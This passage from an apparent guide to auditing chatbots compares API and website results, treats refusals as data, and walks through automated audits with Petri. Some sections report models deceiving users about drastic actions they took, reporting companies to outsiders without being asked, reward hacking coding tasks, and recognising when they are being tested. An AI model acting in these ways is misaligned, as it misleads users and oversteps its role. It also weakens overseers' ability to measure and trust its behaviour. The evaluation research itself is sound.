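The mean rank correlation was 0.52, so API rankings only roughly predicted how the products would rank. The correlation was lowest where the systems scored almost the same. On MMLU, for example, they all scored between about 92% and 96%, so chance could have reordered them even within a single route. Some reversals were larger. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet beat Haiku by five points through the API but trailed it by less than one on the website.

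The choice between the API and the website could change the result of the consumer group's comparison of two product versions. On the test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% against 93.9%). Subtracting 3.4 points from every API score wouldn't correct for this, because the gap for a single system and benchmark ranged from 28 points higher through the API to 3 points higher on the website. The group could ask all its questions through the API and a random sample of them on the website, to check whether the difference between versions also appears there.

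### Why API settings did not close the gap

If the hidden system prompt caused the difference, adding that prompt to the API request should remove the difference. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using system prompts that had circulated publicly. Test-retest agreement through the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%. The average size of the accuracy gap, regardless of direction, hardly changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

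The prompts changed accuracy but often didn't reproduce the website's scores. On the sycophancy test, GPT 5.4 Thinking dropped from 84.8% to 73.4%, near its website score of 75.6%, but Gemini 3 Flash Fast dropped from 85.8% to 55.9%, below its website score of 66.8%. On HellaSwag, GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, although it scored 91.3% on the website. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't rule out the real prompts as a cause of the differences between the API and the website.

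The researchers also varied the temperature and a related setting, top-p, which limits the model to more likely words. In eight tests, neither produced a significant change in accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect, of 2.2 points, in one of eight tests. Scores rose about as often as they fell, whereas the websites nearly always scored worse, so different default settings are unlikely to explain the gap. However, these tests covered only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gap was already small, so they don't show whether such settings matter more for sycophancy.

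The API and the chat interface may still have run different checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model. Wang and colleagues could match the checkpoints only approximately, which they treat as a central limitation. If a company used a smaller or older checkpoint on its website, part of the gap would come from the model rather than the layers around it. Users get the worse answer in either case, but researchers can't determine the cause.

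### Gaps in both directions

Other studies suggest that the API does not always give the more favourable results. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions about bias and safety, three times through the API and three times through the website, with web search on and off. Without search, the website was two to three points less accurate than the API. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points and made the website more accurate than the API on one of the two benchmarks.

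Their result on BBQ without search also points the opposite way from that of Wang and colleagues, who found that the same model did better on the website. The difference Encarnación and colleagues found was small and may be chance. The two teams also drew different questions. One visited the ChatGPT website without logging in, while the other used paid enterprise accounts, and the website may not behave the same way for both.

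Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found much larger differences. They asked Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini models to rate a pseudo-scientific claim from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus). The claim begins with accepted ideas about evolution and stretches them into a case for keeping ethnic groups separate. They also included a statement of settled science and a refuted one, and all the models rated these correctly through both the API and the chat interface.

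They collected ratings four times between October 2025 and February 2026. In the first round, Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. About two weeks later they averaged 71 and barely varied. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. On 7 November, just before the second round, Elon Musk reposted a message about a change to Grok's system prompts, but Grok's developer, xAI, published no official notice. This looks like a silent update to the website alone, and researchers who used only the API would have missed it.

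By February the gap had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API, while on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 and 42 in the other two, for an average of 5.5 that matches none of its answers. In one run, the model wrote 40 and then added 0. The researchers interpret the zeros as a malfunction because Grok's reasoning modes never answered 0.

Other products also differed, though not always in the same direction. GPT-4.1 gave the claim 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15.0 and 35.7. These figures come from one claim in one wording, with few runs on the website. The researchers set the temperature to 0 in the API but couldn't on the websites, which may explain some of the extra variation there but is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 70 points.

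The same model can be available through more than one API, and its scores can differ between them. Scarso and colleagues first used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, but stopped when scores differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the companies' own APIs.

The gap in safety between API and chat responses depends on where a company puts its protections. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in English and French against six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill. In 145 of 420 adversarial conversations, or 35%, the chatbot generated harmful content in full. The rate was 2% for Claude, where the model itself resisted nearly every attempt, and 5% for Meta AI, where a separate filter blocked requests before the model responded. An API test of Meta's model would miss that filter.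 Gemini's rate was 62%, and its website, at 67%, added essentially no protection. Steel and colleagues report in a policy memo that an update to Gemini during the audit, which ran from May to June 2026, left its overall rate about the same but raised the rates for some harms and lowered them for others.

### Refusals and other missing answers

Some prompts never produce an answer that researchers can score. If this happens more often for one target or one group of users, leaving those prompts out distorts the comparison.

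In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and described the person as either American or North Korean. Two models always answered, but the third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which in this case would remove the clearest sign of unequal treatment.

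Scoring the refusals like any other answer distorted the results further. A tool that counts biased words found none in most of the polite refusals. Including them lowered the ratio of its bias score for North Koreans to its score for Americans from 2.16 to 1.95, so the group that Llama refused more often looked better treated. Model judges that could distinguish biased from unbiased answers had the same problem, because they scored one response at a time and couldn't compare refusal rates across groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside its bias score and adding a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. Their evidence on refusals comes from one model, but the argument applies to any score that depends only on the text of each response.

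A text search can miscount refusals. In the second set of prompts, 20 of Llama's refusals contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, so a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed them. Without those 20, the measured ratio of refusals between the two groups would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The right denominator depends on the claim. Suppose the old version of the consumer group's chatbot answers all 1,000 prompts and endorses the user's false belief in 150. The new version refuses 200 prompts and endorses the belief in 120 of the 800 it answers. Both endorse it in 15% of their answers, but the new version does so for only 12% of prompts. The 15% figure measures how often the chatbot endorses the belief when it answers, and the 12% figure measures how often a user gets bad advice. If the 200 prompts had timed out instead, the group wouldn't know what the answers would have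 been, and the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32%.

Refusals and technical failures therefore need separate counts. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave psychological questionnaires to 22 models and examined the missing answers. One model had 17 because it refused or asked for more information. Another had 53, but it had usually attempted the task and the researchers' software couldn't read the result. Unlike the first model's gaps, these are mostly a fault in collection rather than a finding about the model's behaviour.

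Researchers can also test whether missing answers affect their conclusions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, leaves out refusals, reports how many answers are missing for each model and condition, and then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the question's most common answer. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the missing data. An unchanged conclusion could still be wrong, because a model may refuse the prompts on which it would have given an unusual answer.

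### A collection checklist

For every response, researchers should log:

- the exact prompt, its number and the number of the repeat, along with any earlier messages and any system prompt they supplied;
- the route, the model name on the page or in the API, and any dated version;
- the date, time and time zone;
- the type of account, or the fact that nobody was logged in, with the country and network;
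- the settings for memory, search, tools, temperature and reasoning, marked "unknown" where the company hides them;
- the complete original response, with its links, before any cleaning;
- the outcome, any error message and the number of attempts.

When collecting responses through the chat interface, saving the whole page is safer than using the copy button. Pu and colleagues found that the button left out the short introduction that ChatGPT displayed above GPT-5.4's answers. A saved page also lets researchers fix a mistake in their extraction program without asking the question again.

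They should fix the treatment of each outcome before collection starts and apply it to every target:

| Outcome | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The model refuses | Keep the refusal and don't resend the prompt. Resending until the model answers hides the refusal. Report the rate for each target and group. |
| The model gives a disclaimer, then answers | Score the answer and count the disclaimer separately. |
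| A safety filter blocks the prompt or answer | Count it as the product's behaviour, separately from refusals by the model. |
| The website blocks the software or reaches a usage limit | Count it as a collection failure. Stop, and collect the missing answers later only if the terms allow it, on every target in the comparison. |
| The answer doesn't finish in time | Resend a fixed number of times with the same time limit. Report what is still missing and the range of scores it allows, since long answers are more likely to time out. |
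| The software can't read the answer | Have a person read it, without knowing which target wrote it, before marking it as missing. |

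## Holding long conversations with a simulated user

The consumer group asks 200 questions and ends each conversation after one answer. This shows whether the chatbot endorses a false belief when the user first mentions it, but not what it does when the user rejects the correction, or admits three messages later that he has already doubled his dose. The group can't write those later messages in advance, because what a user says next depends on what the chatbot just said, but an auditor model can write them during the conversation.

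### What a single question misses

Some responses are harmful only because of what came before them. In one conversation from *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, a simulated older man said in his first message that his father had beaten him as a child. In his third, he changed the subject to the cost of his medicines. GPT-5.5 kept to the new subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro brought up the beatings again in its seventh reply and connected them with his present loneliness. The reply was gentle and might have been suitable if he had just mentioned the beatings himself, but he had changed the subject several messages earlier.

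Risk can also build up from details that mean little on their own. In another *EMPATH* scenario, a woman insists she is only a little tired, but mentions in passing that she hasn't left her bed in a week, has given her cat away and cancelled her therapy. The target has to combine these details and give them more weight than her denials.

A model's results on single questions may be a poor guide to how it behaves in long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 was safer than Opus 5 on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations.

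### An audit with Petri, step by step

Petri is free software for running such conversations, which Anthropic released in October 2025. An audit with the current version, as Meridian Labs documents it, has six steps:

1. The researchers write a seed instruction or choose one of more than 170 that come with the tool. One of these tests for sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.
2. The auditor makes a plan. From one paragraph of instructions, it invents the user and drafts the system prompt that the target will receive.
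3. The auditor sends an opening message, reads the response and writes the next message. It can also invent tools for the target, such as an email account. When the target opens the inbox, the auditor writes the emails that appear there.
4. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. The target has no record of the attempt that failed.
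5. The conversation ends when the auditor stops it or reaches the maximum number of turns, which is 30 by default.
6. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy. It gives a written reason for each score and cites the messages that support it.

Simulated tools let researchers test situations that would take days to build by hand. Anthropic put targets to work in fictional companies, hid evidence of wrongdoing in the companies' files, and recorded whether the targets reported it to outsiders. It then removed one element of the scenario at a time. Targets reported wrongdoing less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, and when the company's leaders were not involved in it. Some tried to report a company whose only supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy, which suggests they were following a familiar story pattern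 more than weighing the harm.

Rollback helps the auditor find failures, but it makes their frequency harder to measure. The auditor gets several attempts, as in the jailbreak study that sampled 392 responses per prompt, and it may make more attempts on one target than on another. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) switched rollback off so that each seed produced one conversation, then switched it back on for three targets and raised the limit from 30 auditor turns to 235. For all three, the worst branch was more concerning than the single conversation. To compare two versions of a chatbot, the consumer group should switch rollback off or fix the number of attempts.

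### Petri 3.0, Bloom and the move to Meridian Labs

The first version of Petri came with 111 seeds and a trial on 14 models, which Anthropic called "very provisional". Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and new ways to make the conversations realistic. Petri 3.0 splits the auditor and the target into separate components, so researchers can adapt one without changing the other.

An add-on called Dish uses this method to test products instead of bare models. In a standard audit, the auditor makes up the target's system prompt and tools. With Dish, the target runs inside a real coding product (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI) with that product's own prompt and tools, and the auditor writes to it as a human user would. This closes part of the gap between API and product that Wang and colleagues measured, but only for coding products, not for the ChatGPT or Gemini websites.

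Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, another of Anthropic's open-source tools. Petri looks for many behaviours at once, while Bloom examines one in depth. The researchers name a behaviour, Bloom generates scenarios that test for it, and Petri's auditor runs them. Meridian Labs recommends Bloom for measuring a single behaviour reproducibly, so it would suit the consumer group better than Petri's built-in seeds.

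Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software and now runs the project with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the tool independent of any AI company so that others would accept its results as neutral. The handover helps, but many of the seeds and scoring dimensions still come from Anthropic, whose own models are among those the tool compares.

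### What Petri's scores compare

In January 2026, Anthropic used Petri 2.0 to compare models from several companies. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all 181 seed scenarios on every target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then scored every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per target. Using judges from three companies limits the effect of any judge that favours its own company's models. The scores are not independent, however, because they all come from the same 181 scenarios.

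Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, at about the same level. Both rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. GPT models were the least likely to take drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Grok 4 deceived users more than the others did, often by taking such a step and then misdescribing it when the user asked about it.

Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparisons, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour. Suppose 18 of the 181 seeds can lead a target to deceive the user. If the target scores 0.5 on each of those, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05. If the researchers add 18 more seeds of the same kind, the average rises to 0.09, although the target hasn't changed. The average therefore doesn't measure how often users encounter deception.

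Comparing two targets is safer because both face the same seeds, but the result still depends on which seeds are used. If one target deceives users about money and another about code, adding scenarios about code will make the second look worse.

Anthropic has since repeated the comparison for newer models. According to *Petri*, an online summary of the tool, the comparison for Claude Mythos Preview used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. These were all newer than the auditors and judges used in January, so a change in score between the two comparisons could come from them as easily as from the models being tested.

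Anthropic also runs a larger internal audit of each new Claude model and compares it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had the best results of any Anthropic model up to July 2026. The newest comparison is for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, which was more likely than its predecessors to treat the audit as a test. These internal audits don't help a buyer choose between companies, and the developers of the models that Anthropic ranked in January have since released newer ones.

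### Two audits of mental-health conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit built with Petri to test how chatbots treat people with psychiatric vulnerabilities. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for a risky act, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations. The paper calls these models consumer chatbots, but the researchers accessed them through an API, without the products' own prompts, filters or memory.

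A conversation ended when the auditor decided that the target had failed, or after ten turns. A judge scored every response from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose on average as the conversations went on, fastest when the user had mania or psychosis. Individual conversations followed one of four patterns: they stayed safe throughout, got worse gradually, went wrong after the first turn and never improved, or got worse and then recovered.

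The researchers' explanation is that support that helps most people can worsen a particular illness. For example, agreement may comfort someone who is sad but strengthen a delusion. Two further tests support this. When the auditor played a healthy adult with the same six aims, the targets' responses were less concerning. The researchers also replaced the first response to score 7 or more in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the target's responses scored about 0.4 points lower than in a matched conversation with the original response. One bad response therefore makes later ones worse, but the effect is small, so most of the concern in later turns must have another source, such as the target's general tendencies or continued pressure from the auditor.

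The rise over turns is harder to interpret. A reviewer quoted in the published *Peer Review File* objected that the researchers had filled in the missing turns of short conversations by repeating the last score. Because a conversation stops when the target fails, this fills the later turns with high scores, even for a chatbot that would have recovered. The reviewer was satisfied with the revised paper, but some filled-in scores probably remain. The revised test of the rise has 7,289 degrees of freedom, which can't exceed the number of data points, and the conversations contained only 6,329 turns. The experiment with replaced responses avoids this problem because its conversations continued after the failure.

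Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02) and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Since Claude models were both auditor and judge, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5, the next best target, had received in the main audit. They conclude that the shared model family did not cause Claude's lead. But the two scores came from different auditors and judges, and GPT-5 might also have scored lower with itself as the judge. Ruling this out would require testing both targets with GPT-5 as auditor and judge.

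Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", because 30 profiles can't represent everyone with a mental illness. But they also told the auditor to plan messages that were likely to make the target fail. Real patients may be less persistent, so the scores may overstate their risk. The results are more useful for identifying which users and models need attention than for estimating how often harm occurs.

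*EMPATH* uses the same three roles but scores whole transcripts on 19 metrics in five groups: crisis handling, therapeutic quality, conversational integrity, emotional safety, and cultural adaptation. Its 140 seeds and 34 invented users cover Mexican Spanish and US English, though Chacón Sartori has so far reported results only for Mexican Spanish. The judge first copies numbered quotations from the transcript, then scores each metric and cites the quotations that support the score. The software rejects any score without cited evidence.

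This rule lets a reader check a score against the conversation, but it doesn't make the judge strict. Chacón Sartori had the same judge score 57 conversations again with a rubric that replaced each ten-point scale with five yes-or-no questions. For detecting a crisis, for example, one question is whether the chatbot asked about a plan, its timing or access to means. The score is the share of questions passed, multiplied by ten. The average fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and the order of the models changed:

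| Model | Ten-point scale | Five yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 6.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 7.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.05 | 6.84 |

Each average comes from only 19 conversations, one per metric, so neither ranking is reliable. When Chacón Sartori ran every scenario five times, Claude Opus 4.7's score for directing users to crisis services ranged from 2 to 10, although it was the steadiest of the three models overall. He attributes this variation to the model being tested, and such inconsistency would be alarming for a user in crisis. But the auditor also wrote new messages in each run, so some of the variation may come from the simulated user. Repeating the conversation with fixed user messages would show how much comes from the model itself.

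Like SIM-VAIL, these tests covered bare models, without a service's own system prompt. A support service in Mexico might use its system prompt to add local helpline numbers, which would most affect the metrics that depend on local resources. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, where part of the metric set originated, but none of the three systems tested was MindSurf's.

### How the auditor's set-up moves the score

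Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much the scores depend on the materials that researchers give the auditor. They used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, which they define as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. In one condition, the auditor received only its usual instructions. In another, it could also look through a real open-source codebase for inspiration. In a third, it received transcripts of the target's attempts at a benchmark for reward hacking. Three judges scored 20 conversations for nearly every combination, on a scale from 1 to 10:

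| Auditor | Target | Usual instructions | With codebase | With benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

When Grok audited the Grok target, the codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited the same target, the transcripts raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Changing only the auditor also had a large effect. With the usual instructions, the target scored 4.8 with Grok as the auditor and 1.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so reports that each gave only one of these scores would give very different impressions of the same model.

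The transcripts explain little of the increase. The auditor had also received the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what the benchmark tests. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, reward hacking rose nearly as much. A description of the behaviour seems to have helped the auditor more than records of how this target behaved. The increase disappeared when the researchers used another team's seeds for the same behaviour. Giving the auditor a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairings.

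It isn't clear why a codebase lowers the reward hacking scores. It may tie the auditor to a project that offers fewer temptations to cheat, in which case the audit with a codebase misses reward hacking that the target is capable of. Or the target may cheat less when the work looks real, in which case the audit without a codebase exaggerates the problem. The judges' realism ratings rose most in the two pairings where the score fell sharply, which fits both explanations.

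Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy, but the comparison between targets could still change. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and had the usual instructions, DeepSeek scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok scored 3.4. When it had the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok scored 5.0. The new order could be chance, but DeepSeek no longer looks clearly more sycophantic. Relative scores therefore depend on the auditor's materials as well as the choice of seeds. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting several auditors before choosing one.

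Companies' safety filters can restrict that choice. In tests of whether targets would follow harmful instructions, OpenAI's filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as auditor unless it had the codebase. Claude Sonnet 5, the original judge, refused to score so many transcripts that the researchers replaced it with three open-weight models.

An auditor can also learn to manufacture alarming findings, as one did when Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) rewarded it for transcripts that a judge found concerning. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. Researchers risk making the same mistake by hand if they keep rewriting a seed until the transcripts look dramatic. Running the seed on a target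 known to behave well would help them notice the problem.

### When the target recognises the test

A long simulated conversation gives the target model many chances to notice that the exchange isn't real. The user may behave implausibly, or two invented documents may contradict each other. Petri 2.0 distinguishes these cues, which researchers can usually remove, from cues that the scenario requires. For example, a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority, even if doing so looks suspicious.

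Anthropic tried two remedies. The first was a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target receives it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. For the second, staff rewrote the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing statements that implied nobody was supervising the target, and moving the opportunity to misbehave to a later, less obvious point.

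They measured how often targets said in their reasoning that they were in a test. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced this by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 20% of its conversations would still do so in about 10% after a drop of 47.3%. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about the effect on this. In the current version of Petri, the classifier is off by default.

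The remedies also led several targets to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the opportunity, because it now came late and among routine material. A low score may therefore mean that the target noticed the opportunity and didn't act on it, or that it never noticed it. An audit should also record whether the target reached the relevant email or file, because researchers can't otherwise tell the two cases apart.

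Ahlqvist and colleagues used a more demanding test of realism. They showed a copy of the target two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the copy would choose the audit half the time. With standard Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time.

Their main remedy, critique refinement, has the auditor draft four versions of each action. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the most realistic result. The share of audits that passed as real use rose to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It rose only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In separate tests on coding tasks, running the target inside a real coding product raised the share from 9% to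 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but to no more than 3% for the other four models. Most models could still nearly always pick out the audit when asked.

Simulated users convince people more easily than they convince models. Twenty-seven clinicians rated exchanges from SIM-VAIL and called only 1% of them clearly artificial. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found no conversation in which the target model recognised that it was being audited. But clinicians may miss cues that a model picks up, and the target models may have detected the audit without mentioning it in their responses.

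The more realistic audits also found more concerning behaviour in both Claude models and in Gemini, but less in GPT-5.5. In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, usually when it had been bluntly ordered to ignore wrongdoing and had no human to turn to. The realistic audits never created that situation. They placed harmful requests inside routine work, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with these more often. More realistic scenarios can therefore make one company's model look better and another's look worse, even when neither model has changed.

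Another reason critique refinement makes targets harder to compare is that a copy of each target guides the auditor, so different targets get different tests. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the purpose of the seed in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8, and its audits strayed much further from their seeds. Using one model to criticise the drafts for every target would keep the test procedure the same, but might make the audits somewhat less realistic.

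Recent models have become more aware that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how strongly signs of test awareness were connected with what the model did. In 43% of audit transcripts, the score was at least 6 out of 10, the level at which awareness is linked to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 would behave better or worse with real users than it did in the audit.

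## Comparing one response with another or with a reference

The consumer group now has a file of answers from each version of the chatbot and must turn pairs of texts into numbers. It can ask whether two responses are different, whether one is better, and whether either is correct. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, because two chatbots can give the same good advice in different words or make a mistake in identical words, and the better of two responses may still be dangerous.

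Take again the man on lisinopril who asks about ibuprofen for his back. The old version replies, "It is not safe to take ibuprofen for back pain while you are on lisinopril." The new version gives the same sentence without the "not". The pharmacist's reference answer is "Avoid ibuprofen with lisinopril, because together they can harm your kidneys." Six methods compare these invented answers as follows:

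| Method | Old answer and new answer | Old answer and pharmacist's | New answer and pharmacist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole text | Different | Different | Different |
| Exact match on an extracted "safe" or "unsafe" | Different | Same | Different |
| Word overlap (Jaccard, 0 to 1) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | Very high | Fairly high | Fairly high |
| Entailment | Contradiction | Pharmacist's answer supports it | Contradiction |
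| Checklist of three items | Not applicable | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The embedding row is an estimate from published tests, and the other rows follow from the wording of the answers. The dangerous answer has slightly more word overlap with the pharmacist's answer than the safe one does.

Some studies use a different method for each thing they measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) used embeddings to measure how much the models' answers differed, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro to score the quality of the answers, and entailment to check them against authoritative sources.

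### Extracting the answer

The simplest method reduces each response to a short answer, such as a letter, a number or "yes", and checks whether it matches the reference. The score is the share of responses that match. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces. This method suits questions with one right answer and few ways to write it. It fails when the script extracts the wrong answer. For example, a script that looks for the word "safe" would label both versions' answers "safe".

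Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured how much such rules matter. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. For part of the study, they scored the same stored responses under different rules, so any change in score came from the rule alone. One model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when its response had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the right answer.

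That case is extreme. The choice of extraction rule affected eight models, by a median of 1.3 percentage points. A poor rule may therefore barely change most targets' scores but badly distort one, and the error then looks like a real difference between models. Reading a few dozen responses from each target would usually reveal the problem.

Some rules conflicted with the benchmark's instructions. One benchmark asked for a code describing a vulnerability's severity on the final line, but its script took the last code anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one found a code. Another script took the first answer letter in a written explanation, so an explanation that began by rejecting option A could be counted as choosing A.

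How the benchmark handled unreadable answers had an even larger effect. On one task, the script could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting them as wrong would have given it 0.2%. Neither score is good evidence of how much the model knows about cybersecurity.

Exact match also needs a complete list of acceptable answers. "APT28" and "Fancy Bear" are two names for the same hacking group, and a script that lists only one will mark the other wrong. On questions about who carried out an attack, scores varied by up to 70 points depending on how the rules treated aliases and related groups.

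A reference answer can be wrong too. Berriche and colleagues picked out questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and an automated search of sources confirmed errors in 238 of the 998 questions it checked. Since they checked only suspicious questions, the error rate across all the questions is probably much lower.

Berriche and colleagues then reran all the benchmarks with one set of rules and a model to extract the answers. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The rerun also changed prompts and generation settings, so extraction explains only part of the movement. They did not test whether the same faults are as common outside cybersecurity.

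### Word overlap and other text measures

When responses are full sentences, researchers can count the words they share. Jaccard similarity is

J = (number of different words in both texts) / (number of different words in either text).

The old answer has 15 distinct words and the new one has 14, all of which also appear in the old one, so J = 14/15 = 0.93. The pharmacist's answer shares only "ibuprofen" and "lisinopril" with each of them, so its similarity is 2/24 to the old answer and 2/23 to the new one. The second score is slightly higher only because the new answer has one fewer distinct word.

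A related measure, token F1, combines the share of the response's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest series that appears in the same order in both texts.

These measures take little computation, and anyone can check them by hand. They are useful for finding nearly identical responses, such as when a chatbot gives the same stock warning to hundreds of questions. They work poorly on free text because people can say the same thing in different words. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared four models' answers with human answers. Average ROUGE-L scores were only 7% to 13%, yet an entailment model detected contradictions in fewer than 7% of each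 model's answers.

Researchers can also compute a figure for each response and compare the averages. Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, did this for 1,320 simulated health conversations. Each of 11 topics, such as sleep and diabetes, had a neutral question and a version that mentioned a social media influencer. Scherr sent each version 20 times to each of three OpenAI models through the API. The models represented different levels of access: GPT-4o, which free users had until February 2026; GPT-5.2-chat, which ran the ChatGPT website at the time; and GPT-5.2-thinking, the paid model. Scherr analyzed only the first response in each conversation.

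One of the measures was the Flesch reading ease score, where higher means easier:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

| Model | Average length in words | Average reading ease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 227 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 305 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 423 | 42.8 |

US health authorities recommend a score of about 60 to 80 for material given to patients. Scherr reports that none of the responses reached this level, but the highest score in the paper is 70.2, so at least one did. The averages are still far below that range. This may be partly because Scherr's system prompt asked for three website recommendations, and a web address can count as a very long word.

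Responses scored about 3.7 points lower on reading ease when the question mentioned an influencer. The influencer may not be the cause, because the paired questions also differed in other ways. For example, the user says they don't know where to begin in the neutral question about exercise, but not in the influencer version.

Scherr's other scores may not measure what they are meant to measure. VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words in a text, gave GPT-5.2-thinking the lowest score, which Scherr interprets as a colder tone. But a response that lists more warning signs also contains more negative words. VADER would rate the new version's reply about ibuprofen as more positive than the old version's, because the new reply describes the combination as safe.

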